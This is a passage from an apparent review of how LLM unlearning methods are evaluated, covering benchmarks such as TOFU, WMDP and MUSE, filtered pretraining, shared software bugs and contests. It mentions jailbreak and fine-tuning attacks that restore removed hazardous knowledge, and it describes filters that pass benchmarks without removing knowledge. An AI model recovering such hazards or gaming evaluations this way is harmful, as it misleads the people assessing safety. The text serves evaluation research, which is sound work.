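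*RepSelect* is also more relevant to removing hazardous knowledge. The people in *K-Bench* are invented, and the models learned about them in a short round of fine-tuning. A model learns biology from a huge number of documents during its original training, so removing that knowledge may depend on the model in other ways. The *K-Bench* results are a good reason to test hazard removal on several models, but the benchmark's ranking shouldn't decide which method to use.

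### Does size make unlearning easier?

Models from different families differ in architecture, training data and much else besides size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, avoided most of this problem by comparing different sizes of one family, Qwen2.5. They tested SimNPO and their own method, MASC, which lowers the probability of a word to be forgotten only until plausible alternatives can compete with it.

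Larger models memorised more of the target texts during fine-tuning, and their word-for-word recall grew faster than their ability to answer reworded questions. After unlearning, forgetting scores were about the same at every size, while retention was better in the larger models. The better retention is encouraging, but larger models usually have higher retention scores even before unlearning. Comparing the share of its original ability that each model kept would show more clearly whether the larger models were also damaged less.

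*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) reports that, after gradient ascent, larger models were better at suppressing the unwanted facts when asked about them directly, but kept more of them in biographies. A researcher who used only direct questions would therefore conclude that larger models forget better, even though much of the information is still there. Facts that appeared often in the original training data were also harder to remove at every model size. That could matter for removing hazardous knowledge, because much of the basic science behind it is widely published.

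The ranking of methods may also change with model size. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes ETW, which applies the strongest unlearning to words that are hard for the model to predict, since these tend to carry the real information, and compares it with NPO and other methods on TOFU. The table shows TOFU's forgetting score, a p-value, after removing 10% of the authors. A score above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the unlearned model and one trained only on the other authors.

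| Method | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETW | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

ETW passes on the two smaller models and fails on the largest, while NPO passes on all three. But the largest model belongs to an older generation of Llama, so size may not be the cause. The 7B model also lost only 1.8% of its retention score with ETW, compared with 6.3% with NPO, so ETW may have run with a gentler setting. Koh and colleagues tested WMDP on only one model, a 3B, so their results don't show whether the same reversal would occur with hazardous knowledge.

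Results are mixed for models that handle images as well as text. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026), the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 lost less of its other abilities than the 7B version did as the forget set grew from 5% to 20% of the data. The researchers suggest that a larger model has spare capacity to absorb the changes.

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found the opposite pattern for retention in another family, Qwen3-VL. The 8B model leaked less about the people it was meant to forget, but its score on other people fell to 64.0%, compared with 93.7% for the 4B model. In one LLaVA-1.5 comparison, the 7B and 13B models had the same main forgetting score, but two other measures of leakage were roughly twice as high in the 13B model. These papers deal with personal identities and give no rule for predicting a larger model's result from a smaller one's.

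### The distance to models in use

Most of the experiments described so far use models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. *UCD* (2025) attributes this to the computing power required, since models such as Llama-2-7B are about as large as most university labs can handle. With eight high-end graphics processors, the paper's researchers could run existing methods on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

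They did reach 70 billion parameters with their own method, but it uses smaller models to correct the large model's output as it is generated. On TOFU, its forgetting came close to that of a retrained model, with a retention score of about 62% instead of 45%. The method doesn't remove anything from the large model's weights, so it offers no protection if someone obtains those weights and runs the model without the correction.

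*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) reports that PINT, an unlearning method that changes the model's weights, scales to models of 70 billion parameters. PINT trains the model so that its internal state after reading part of a forget text reveals as little as possible about the next word. The tests include hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. However, the paper compares PINT with other methods only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show which method is best for a 70B model.

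Some models in use are much larger still. DeepSeek-V3, released openly in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, more than 80 times as many as an 8B model, though it uses only 37 billion of them for each word. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. No one appears to have published a result for removing hazardous knowledge from the weights of a model of DeepSeek-V3's size.

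Models used in unlearning experiments differ from today's leading models in more than size. In the first WMDP paper, GPT-4 scored 81.6% on biology, higher than either model that underwent unlearning, and today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4. They can also reason at length and use tools, which may help them work out a missing fact from others they still know. An 8B model's failure to recover a fact is therefore weak evidence that a much stronger model would fail too.

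Outside researchers can't close this gap for closed models unless the developer gives them access to the weights or to the process that generates the text. Every unlearning method in *K-Bench* needs one of these, and the providers' online services offer neither, so none of the methods could run on the eight models that its researchers could reach only through those services.

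## Can results from different setups be compared afterwards?

Results from different setups can be only partly compared afterwards, and the best corrections need more than the published scores. A reader can use two papers' tables to adjust for chance and for different starting scores, but not to work out what either method would have scored with a different stopping rule. That requires the unlearned models themselves or new training runs.

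### Matching methods at equal retention

It is hard to choose between a method that forgets more and one that retains more. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) address this with a procedure they call "unlearning with control". They partly undo the unlearning until every model retains about the same amount, then compare only how much of the target is left.

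To undo part of the unlearning, they average the weights from before and after it:

mixed weights = (1 − m) × weights before + m × weights after

At m = 0 the result is the base model, and at m = 1 it is the fully unlearned model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the base model's retention score.
2. Decide what share of that score the mixed model must keep. Wang and colleagues use 95% for Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama-2-7B.
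3. Search for the largest m that keeps this share. The search starts at m = 0.5, moves up if retention is high enough and down if it isn't, and halves the remaining range each time.
4. Score the mixed model on the forget test.

They measure both forgetting and retention with extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must see before it can finish it word for word. The researchers give the model a question and the first k tokens of the true answer (tokens are words or pieces of words). They look for the smallest k from which the model produces the rest exactly:

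extraction strength = 1 − k / (number of tokens in the answer)

If a model must be given the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to produce the rest, its extraction strength is 0.7. A model that needs none of them scores 1, and a model that can't finish the answer from any starting point scores 0. Wang and colleagues compared five scores under four kinds of attack, including jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning on the forget set. They chose extraction strength because its values before the attacks correlated most consistently with its values afterwards.

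The table shows their results for removing 5% of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B. KL is gradient ascent with a retain term that keeps the model's predictions on other texts close to the base model's.

| Method | Retention before mixing | Target left before mixing | Retention after mixing | Target left after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
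| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| KL | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Before mixing, gradient ascent forgets more than NPO but retains less. After mixing, NPO is clearly better, because gradient ascent had removed the target by making the whole model unusable, and nearly all of the target came back once the model was usable again.

However, this version of NPO has a retain term and gradient ascent does not, so the two differ in more than their forget loss. KL is a fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of retain term as NPO. With a well-chosen weight on that term, KL did about as well as NPO. When the researchers removed 1% or 10% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, KL left 0.05 and 0.28 of the target, respectively, while GradDiff left 0.03 and 0.10, and NPO left 0.25 and 0.37. Wang and colleagues conclude that older methods can match or beat newer ones if tuned properly.

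The results for Phi-1.5 are less favourable to the older methods. NPO beat both KL and GradDiff at 1% and 10%, and tied with KL at 5%. Plain gradient ascent left less of the target than NPO at 5% and 10%, but did worse on reworded versions of the same questions, so it had probably overfitted to the exact wording.

Small differences in these results mean little. In the 5% experiment on Llama-2-7B, KL left 0.54 of the target with a retain weight of 7 and 0.10 with a weight of 10. A difference that large between neighbouring settings probably reflects noise as well as the change in weight.

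### How equal is equal retention?

The matching is only approximate. Keeping 90% of Llama-2-7B's retention score requires at least 0.745, but the mixed models in the 5% experiment scored between 0.71 and 0.78, possibly because the published search procedure returns the last mixture it tried, even if that mixture fell below the limit. NPO and KL ended below the limit and gradient ascent above it. This was slightly unfair to gradient ascent but is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

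The required share of retention may matter more. Wang and colleagues say that the ranking stays the same when they change it, but their own numbers for Llama-2-7B disagree:

| Share of retention required | Target left by gradient ascent | Target left by NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.12 |

Gradient ascent beats NPO at the 40% and 60% retention requirements but does much worse at 90%. The trade-off curves may really cross, but the NPO column looks odd. A stricter retention requirement should leave more of the target in the model, yet NPO's score fell from 0.28 to 0.12, possibly because the numbers come from different training runs. These results therefore don't firmly establish whether the ranking reverses or stays stable.

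Mixing also has a conceptual weakness, because it tests a diluted version of a harsh run, and a gentler run of the same method might give a better or worse model. Wang and colleagues prefer mixing because retraining takes a lot of compute and small changes in settings can have large, unpredictable effects. Mixing is reasonable for a quick comparison, but it doesn't show the best a method can do.

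The procedure needs the weights from before and after unlearning, so it can't be used when only the reported scores are available. It also doesn't remove differences between base models. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports forgetting and damage relative to each original model, but the same relative drop may be much harder to achieve on one model than on another.

For hazardous knowledge, matching would work best on models that share a starting point, such as Zephyr-7B, on which several teams have run unlearning. Someone with access to the unlearned models could mix each one with the original until all their MMLU scores agree, then test them on the same WMDP questions with the same prompt. This would remove the differences in stopping rule, prompt and question set, but each result would still depend on the team's forget set, retain set and tuning effort.

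### Publishing the whole curve

Shkabrii and colleagues, who introduced PINT, published whole trade-off curves for seven methods on eight benchmarks. On each benchmark, they gave every method the same model, data and training budget. They tried about 2,400 settings, roughly 43 per method and benchmark, which took about 2,000 hours on H100s (high-end graphics processors). They drew each method's curve through its best combinations of forgetting and retention.

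Curves that plot results across settings can show that a problem is not just due to one badly chosen setting. On the MUSE news articles, every method lost at least a third of its retention score before it answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as a retrained model. Readers could not tell from a table with one result per method whether more tuning could have avoided this loss.

Shkabrii and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it, scaled so that a method scores 1 if it reaches the target level of forgetting with no loss of retention. The target is the retrained model's score on TOFU and MUSE, and the chance level on WMDP. PINT averaged 0.95, and no other method averaged above 0.90.

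The calculation involves some judgment. NPO and UNDIAL had higher retention scores than the original model on TOFU because they trained on retain-set answers that are also in the retention test. Shkabrii and colleagues counted any score above the original model's as 100%.

The area under a curve can also hide which method is better at each level of retention loss. The curves of the invented methods A and B, from the discussion of thresholds, crossed just below a 3% loss. Between losses of 1% and 5%, the average accuracy left on the forget test is 40.6% for A and 41.6% for B. These averages make the methods look nearly equal, although A is 15 points better at one end of the range and B is 10 points better at the other.

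*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) uses a Pareto Dominance Ratio instead of averaging the two goals. The ratio counts one method as better than another only if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. By this rule, neither gradient ascent nor NPO is better than the other before mixing. This fairly describes the evidence, but it doesn't help a developer who has to choose between them.

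Curves from different papers are still hard to compare. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) points out that curves can start at different places if the original models differ. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) treats the selection of forget and retain texts as a way to move the whole curve, so a gap between two papers' curves may come from the data rather than the method. The teams also need to have tried a similar number of settings, because trying 100 gives more chances of a lucky result than trying ten.

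### Measuring the distance to a reference model

Researchers can use a reference model to measure how close an unlearned model comes to the intended result. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term "machine unlearning" should apply only to attempts to reach that result, with an exact list of training documents to remove and a stated limit on how far the unlearned model may be from the retrained model.

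Yoon and colleagues want researchers to describe how they obtained the reference model and to report both forgetting and retention relative to it. They accept that retraining a large model is often impossible, and in that case recommend a clearly described substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the model saw the unwanted data.

WMDP has no list of training documents to leave out, so it is described as a test of whether a method suppresses a capability. Even with such a list, a model retrained without those documents may still know a fact because it also appears in documents that stayed in the training data. That is acceptable if the goal is to remove the influence of certain documents, but not if the goal is to keep a model from helping with a biological weapon. A reference model for hazards would have to be one that hasn't learned the dangerous knowledge from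 any source.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) built and released models that come close to this. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. To build the filters, they used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from WMDP's biology forget papers. The "strong" filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main training stage and about 9% in a shorter final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program restored the flagged documents it classified as harmless.

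The researchers tested the models on WMDP biology in three ways. Besides the full test, they used a "robust" set of 868 questions, which left out 405 that three larger models had all answered correctly from the options alone. The third test did not show the model the options together. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer and took the most probable as its choice.

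| Training data | Full test | Robust questions | Options not shown together | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

These results suggest that chance is the wrong target for the full WMDP test. The filtered models had seen very little of the relevant material and still scored about 40%. Much of that score probably comes from clues in the answer options, since always choosing the longest one gives 46%. When it couldn't compare the options, the strongly filtered model scored about 25%, as expected from guessing.

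A version of Zephyr-7B that had never learned the material would probably score higher on the full test than the 29.3% Zephyr-7B scored after CUT, so CUT may have lowered the score too far. But the filtered models' 40% isn't the right target, because Zephyr-7B may be better or worse than those models at using clues in the options.

A lower score also doesn't mean that a method removed more knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues applied Circuit Breaking (called RR above) to their unfiltered model, its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell slightly below that of the filtered models. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the effect, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related papers.

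Researchers could use these models to compare unlearning methods by applying each method to the unfiltered model and measuring how far the result is from a filtered one. Teams could even choose their own forget sets, since they would all be aiming for the same end result. But they would all have to use this base model, which is much weaker than current ones.

### Why a filtered model is only roughly the ideal

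The strong filter removed a lot of harmless text. In a test on labelled documents, its list of terms caught 98% of those related to biological threats, but when the test included ordinary web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A filtered model therefore lacks some normal biology as well as the hazardous material. An unlearning method that preserved normal biology would look further from this reference than it should.

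Filtering also changed the rest of the training. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining documents more than once to match the unfiltered model's token count. With the weak filter, harmless scientific documents replaced removed ones in the final stage. The weakly filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. That task has no obvious connection to biological threats, so the models evidently differ in more than their hazardous knowledge.

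Another complication is that filtered models can still use hazardous information if someone puts it in the prompt. Filtered models did well on questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, but those that also had Circuit Breaking often failed. That failure would count as an error if unlearning were scored by distance to the filtered model, though a developer worried about misuse might welcome it.

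Compute is the main obstacle to building better references. Training one of these models took about 15,600 hours on H100s, nearly eight times as many as the whole PINT comparison. Most research groups could not train a separate reference for every base model in the unlearning literature.

### What a retention test can miss

All three approaches depend on which tests are used, and even two biology tests can give different pictures of retention. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, a model unlearned with RMU correctly answered 74% of MMLU's college biology questions, and one unlearned with Adaptive RMU answered 71%, a difference of five questions. In virology, they scored 49% and 31%. Adaptive RMU also forgot more of the WMDP biology material, but someone who matched the two models on college biology would miss most of the loss in retention that came with this.

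*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found that after RMU removed WMDP biology, scores on standard benchmarks changed only modestly, but the average score on one of the paper's own sets of probing questions fell from 7.8 to 4.5. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) also reports severe damage to harmless knowledge close to the target, and even MMLU's biology questions did not reveal it.

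Shkabrii and colleagues built a cleaner test of this problem. They taught a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then removed the occupations of 256 of them. RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on those occupations close to guessing. Accuracy on the same people's majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU but only to 97% with PINT. A general exam would probably not show this difference, because it has no questions about these people.

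### When the targets differ

These repairs do not work if the researchers wanted to remove different things. Yoon and colleagues treat the boundary of a hazard as a policy choice, which measurement cannot settle.

Suppose one team counts introductory virology as part of the hazard and another wants to keep it. Adaptive RMU's 31% in virology is then better than RMU's 49% for the first team and worse for the second. Comparing the methods at equal retention can't resolve this, because virology belongs in one team's forget test and the other's retention test. Their trade-off curves would measure different things, and each team would need a reference model with a different filter. Someone could still give both models the same exam, but the scores would show only which model answers more virology questions correctly, not which method worked better.

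## What have shared software and contests made uniform?

Shared software and contests have made code, data and scoring more uniform, but mainly for work on removing invented or personal information. Researchers who work on hazardous knowledge can now use the same test questions and the same software to run them, but they still choose their own retain set, tuning effort and stopping rule.

### The same name on different code

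Two papers that name the same method may have run different versions of it. Dorna and colleagues found that the code for TOFU and the code for MUSE used different formulations of NPO. RMU was implemented only for WMDP, and UNDIAL for none of the three benchmarks. To compare these methods on one benchmark, researchers had to reimplement some of them. Mistakes in a reimplementation are easy to miss because a model trained with a faulty loss still produces plausible scores.

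*K-Bench* checked the code it used for such mistakes. Where possible, it fed the same batch of model outputs into the published version of a method's loss and into its own version, and treated any relative difference above 0.00001 as a mismatch. A difference of zero could also mean that the check had accidentally compared a version with itself, so *K-Bench* multiplied one loss by 1.001 and confirmed that the check detected the change.

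Most versions matched. The largest mismatch was in the UNDIAL code from OpenUnlearning, the shared software that Dorna and colleagues maintain. UNDIAL is meant to lower the score of the correct token at each position in a forget-set answer. The software handles the question and answer as one sequence and pads it to a standard length. By convention, it labels the question and padding positions −100 so that it can skip them.

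OpenUnlearning's function used the label −100, which marks positions to skip, as an index into the vocabulary. In Python, a negative index counts back from the end of a list, so the function lowered the score of an arbitrary token, the hundredth from the end, at every position it should have skipped. It also averaged the loss over all positions, so in a sequence with 20 answer tokens and 80 others, four-fifths of the positions in the average would have nothing to do with forgetting.

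The resulting loss differed from the published one by 108% to 176%, depending on the base model. The adjacent function in the code, for another method called WGA, handles both steps correctly, so this looks like an isolated mistake. *K-Bench* fixed it and listed the result as "UNDIAL-corrected".

Dorna and colleagues placed UNDIAL third of eight in their main TOFU ranking. If they used the same function, that result is weak evidence about the method in the UNDIAL paper. A mistake in shared code affects everyone who uses it, but a single fix can also reach all of them.

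Some mismatches are deliberate. The original code for two other methods, SKU and LLMU, assumes that a model uses different tokens to pad a text and to end it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses the same token for both, so *K-Bench* changed the code to restore the loss that the methods' papers describe. The changed versions differ from the original code by 11% to 19% but are probably closer to what the developers intended.

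In ten other cases, *K-Bench* uses a version that differs from the release in ways that could affect the results. Its ELM leaves out one of three loss terms. REVS lowers sensitive tokens in the model's ranking of likely next tokens, and the *K-Bench* version lowers them only about a third as far as the release does. Its ME+AP trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *K-Bench* discloses all these changes.

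Even correct code may not reproduce a result. *K-Bench* followed OpenUnlearning's documented recipe for SimNPO on TOFU, using a loss that had passed *K-Bench*'s own check. The model kept its other abilities but did not forget as reported. On the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, it scored 0.52 and 0.57 in two settings, compared with published values of 0.00001 and 0.0003. The release doesn't record the settings behind the published values, so *K-Bench* could not identify the cause. Another method, RMU, passed the same test.

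### One library for three benchmarks

Dorna and colleagues released OpenUnlearning in March 2025 to put the data, methods and tests of TOFU, MUSE and WMDP in one place. A user writes a short configuration file that names a model, a method, a dataset and the tests to run, then starts the experiment with a single command. To compare two retain sets, the user changes only one entry. Controlled comparisons now take much less work than they did when each benchmark had its own code.

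Their paper lists nine methods, 16 measures and six base models. The software can also check whether forgetting lasts after further training or compression. It includes the LM Evaluation Harness, a library that runs standard exams such as WMDP and MMLU with fixed prompts. Two papers that used the same version should get the same score for an untouched model, which would remove gaps like the six-point difference between *EvoMU* and the conversation study on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

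There is good evidence that people use OpenUnlearning. Users had downloaded its models more than 20,000 times when Dorna and colleagues wrote their paper, and the code pages for TOFU and MUSE listed it as the place where those benchmarks are now maintained. Outside contributors had added methods, including UNDIAL. By September 2026, *K-Bench* counted 13 methods in OpenUnlearning and used it for part of its work. But only five of the 20 published methods that *K-Bench* ranked came ready-made in OpenUnlearning. *K-Bench* implemented a sixth within that framework and, for the other 14, used the developers' releases or wrote its own versions.

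Dorna and colleagues also changed TOFU when they standardised it. The original benchmark tests a model on the same questions it trained on, so they switched to reworded questions. They replaced the original starting models, which had caused users trouble, with newer Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters. They also redefined the truth ratio so that it measures how much a model knows instead of how closely it resembles the reference model. These changes are sensible, but TOFU scores from OpenUnlearning are not directly comparable with those from the 2024 paper.

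In their own comparison of eight methods, Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials. An equal budget helps to prevent cases like the one in *EvoMU*, where a well-tuned GradDiff seemed to beat a badly tuned GradDiff under another name. But a method with few settings still gets a much finer search, because 27 trials can cover three values for each of three settings or 27 values for one. Dorna and colleagues also found that the choice of which trial counts as the best could change the ranking.

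They released more than 450 models from these experiments. This may be the most useful part of the project for comparing results, because anyone can run a new test on the same models without repeating the training.

### Testing the measures themselves

Part of that collection is for testing the measures of forgetting. Dorna and colleagues trained two pools of 30 models each. Models in the first pool learned about the TOFU authors in the forget set, some from question-answer pairs and others from biographies or reworded text. Models in the second were trained on similar material without that information. A higher score here means more knowledge, so a good measure should score the first pool higher.

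The researchers summarise this as the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first pool scores higher than one from the second. A probability of 1 means the measure separates the pools perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

They then took roughly 400 unlearned models, filtered out those that were badly damaged or had not forgotten enough, and tested whether each measure's results held up on the rest. A measure lost marks if a model's score jumped after compression. It also lost marks if an unlearned model relearned the forget set faster than a model that had never seen it, because fast relearning suggests that the measure had failed to detect some remaining knowledge. If the unlearned model's score rose twice as much as the other model's, the measure scored 0.5.

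The table shows seven of the 12 measures. Exact memorisation is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly. LOSS and MinK++ are two of the privacy attacks.

| Measure | Separates the pools | Holds after compression | Holds after relearning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
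| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap with the answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| LOSS attack | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| MinK++ attack | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength performs best, as it did in the separate test by Wang, Han and colleagues. Word overlap, which MUSE relies on, puts about one in five pairs of models in the wrong order. TOFU's answers are full sentences, so a model can match much of the wording while getting the fact wrong. The problem may be smaller on MUSE, where many answers are a single word.

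A measure can rank high on the combined score despite a serious weakness. The probability of a reworded answer is the worst of all 12 measures at distinguishing informed models from uninformed ones, but it ties for third place because it holds up so well after relearning. Dorna and colleagues then used it as one of the four measures in the forgetting score for their comparison of methods.

All of these results, and the comparison of eight methods, come from invented authors and a Llama model with one billion parameters. None of the 12 measures is accuracy on four-choice questions, the usual WMDP score. Extraction strength would be hard to use in its place because it requires a particular text for the model to reproduce, and a model could explain a hazardous procedure in words that match no text. A similar test for hazardous knowledge would need one pool of models with that knowledge and another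 without it. The filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues could be a start, although there are far fewer than 60 of them.

### The first contest: photographs of faces

Contests can standardise more than software does, because the organisers choose the model, the data and the score for everyone. The first large one was at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in 2023. Teams had to take an image classifier that estimated which of ten age groups a person belonged to and make it forget some of its training photographs.

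Success was much easier to define in this setting. Retraining an image classifier takes little enough computing that organisers can compare an entry with the ideal, a model that has actually been retrained. Shankar and colleagues note in their survey that the organisers also counted a method as efficient only if it used less than 20% of the computing time needed for retraining.

Nearly 1,200 teams took part in the contest. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries beat existing algorithms. The comparison somewhat favours the entries because, unlike the older algorithms, they were developed for this contest.

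The contest organisers also tried several versions of one evaluation framework, partly to reduce computation, and the ranking of the leading methods stayed stable. Rankings did conflict in OpenUnlearning, but there Dorna and colleagues made a different kind of change by removing privacy from the score altogether.

The winning methods had some influence on research into image classifiers. The 2024 reference list of *Deep Unlearn*, a later benchmark in that field, includes write-ups from six of the top seven teams. The winning methods had little influence on work on language models. None of the methods included in OpenUnlearning or ranked by *K-Bench* is a contest entry.

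### SemEval-2025 and the LUME data

A second contest dealt with language models directly. It was Task 4 of SemEval-2025, part of an annual series of shared tasks in language processing, and its subject was sensitive content. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *LUME*, describe the data they built for it. LUME contains 1,387 documents of three kinds, each divided almost equally between a forget set and a retain set:

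| Documents | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Invented short stories | 199 | 194 |
| Invented biographies with personal details | 203 | 202 |
| Real biographies from Wikipedia | 295 | 294 |

The invented documents solve a problem with MUSE's Harry Potter books. Facts about Harry Potter also appear on fan sites and in Wikipedia, so a model may have learned them even if it was never trained on the books. A story that a language model wrote for the contest appears nowhere else. The invented people have US social security numbers from a range the authorities never issue, so no real person's number can leak.

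The organisers fine-tuned two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on all the documents and released the models as the starting point. They chose OLMo because its original training data is public. They tested whether a model can complete a document, whether it can answer questions about the document, whether an attacker can tell that the document was in its training data, and how well it does on MMLU.

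Ramakrishna and colleagues first ran four standard methods on the larger model for ten passes each. Gradient ascent, GradDiff and gradient ascent with a retain term called KL all drove scores on the forget set to zero, but at some point they also drove scores on the retain set to zero. GradDiff's retain-set scores later recovered somewhat as it kept training on that set. NPO did less damage, but attackers could still easily detect the forget documents after ten passes. With GradDiff, the attack did worse than chance after about seven passes, which suggests that the model was treating the forgotten documents in an unusual way.

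The contest drew 26 teams, and three of their reports show how much methods varied on the same problem. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) merges the weights of two specialised models into a more balanced one. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) tries to find the layers that hold the unwanted knowledge and trains only selected parts of the model. *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) combines a new unlearning loss with ordinary fine-tuning.

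The merged model came second, with 0.944 on the three LUME tasks but only 0.487 overall. The overall score also counted privacy and general ability. If it was a plain average of the three parts, the other two averaged about 0.26, so even the second-place entry was far from solving the problem.

The SHA256 team's result shows why the other parts matter. Its method scored 0.964 on the tasks with the seven-billion-parameter model, higher than the runner-up's 0.944 if both used the same test data, but MMLU performance fell by 46%. The organisers' paper, *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), likewise reports that most systems in the contest struggled to remove the information completely and keep the model useful.

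They did not compare entries with a reference model, because they considered training one from scratch too expensive. That is a good reason for the real biographies, which OLMo had already seen in its original training. For the invented stories and people, they could have made a reference model by repeating only the fine-tuning and leaving out the forget set, as TOFU does.

The contest's scoring has had more influence than its entries. Dorna and colleagues followed its procedure for combining forgetting, privacy and retention, but they didn't add any of the winning methods to their comparison. The second-placed team argued that the contest's privacy attack and word-overlap tests were not enough to establish that unlearning had worked.

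*K-Bench* also used LUME outside the contest, taking personal records from it to check results on more realistic data. It found conversion errors in 47% of the addresses, so it tested only dates of birth. Errors like these affect every entry in a contest, so they may not change the ranking, but they could distort any estimate of how much information a model retains.

### Could everyone be using the wrong test?

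Uniform tests make scores comparable, but Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that scores on the most popular benchmarks mean little. They looked at 72 papers on unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers.

Their main concern is that the two sets are separate, so a model can do well on both by learning to recognise which set a question comes from. Real questions don't arrive sorted this way. To show the problem on TOFU, they joined two questions into one prompt, one about an author to be forgotten and one about an author to be kept. A reference model answered the second correctly and made up an answer to the first. A model trained to say it doesn't know refused to answer either. ECO, which tries to detect forbidden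 questions and scramble them before the model processes them, let both through in one example and blocked both in many others.

Retention scores for those two methods fell sharply when the questions came in pairs, while gradient ascent's score started lower but hardly changed. A method that looks weak on the usual test can therefore be more stable when the test changes.

One experiment on WMDP changed only the retention test, replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with a term common in the biology forget texts and leaving the correct answer in place. Accuracy across MMLU fell by 27 points for Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU, to near the level of guessing. The untouched Zephyr-7B also lost 12 points, so a little over half of the drop came from unlearning. The contrast was clearer in college biology, where the unlearned model lost 20 points and the untouched one lost 2.

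Their second concern is that researchers may tailor a method to the test. They wrote a filter that searches each TOFU question and answer for a forgotten author's name and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. When they removed 10% of the authors, the filter blocked 99.7% of the questions about them and none of the others. This text search does as well as any method could on accuracy, but it wouldn't pass TOFU's original test, which requires a model to behave like one that never saw the authors.

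In another case, the testing software itself provided a clue to which benchmark a question came from. It adds an introductory line naming each question's subject. The MMLU subjects in the retention test often had "college" in their names, and the WMDP subjects did not. ECO's detector had learned to look for that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the introductory line, the detector's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than random guessing. This is a direct risk of standard software, because any clue in a shared prompt is present in every paper that uses the prompt.

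They also trained their own detector on some of the WMDP questions and kept others for the test. The detector only decided which questions to block, and the model's weights stayed the same. The table compares the detector with RMU on Zephyr-7B.

| Test | Untouched model | RMU | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 31.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.8% |
| MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% | 54.1% |
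| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 49.4% |

In biology, the detector matches RMU and does far less damage to virology, even though all the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights. WMDP scores alone therefore don't show whether a method removes knowledge or only blocks questions. However, the detector had to be trained on WMDP questions. A version trained on WMDP's forget texts did no better than chance.

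### Answers to the objection

The brittleness of all language-model tests can explain only part of the result. Thaker and colleagues accept that small changes in wording often move a score by several points, but the same change lowered the original Zephyr-7B's score much less than the unlearned version's.

Another objection is that the benchmarks were never presented as sufficient on their own. Li and colleagues warned that testing on WMDP alone could give "a false sense of model safety". Thaker and colleagues acknowledge such warnings but found four papers that tested only on WMDP.

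Dorna and colleagues largely accept this criticism and list it among their work's limitations. They say that the division into forget and retain sets needs more scrutiny, and they invite contributions that would add the new tests to OpenUnlearning. Their reworded questions and relearning tests make it harder to succeed by memorising the test, but they don't cover questions that mix forget and retain content. Peleg and colleagues' training set, SUITE, comes closer to covering them because it includes harmless questions that share words with the forbidden ones.

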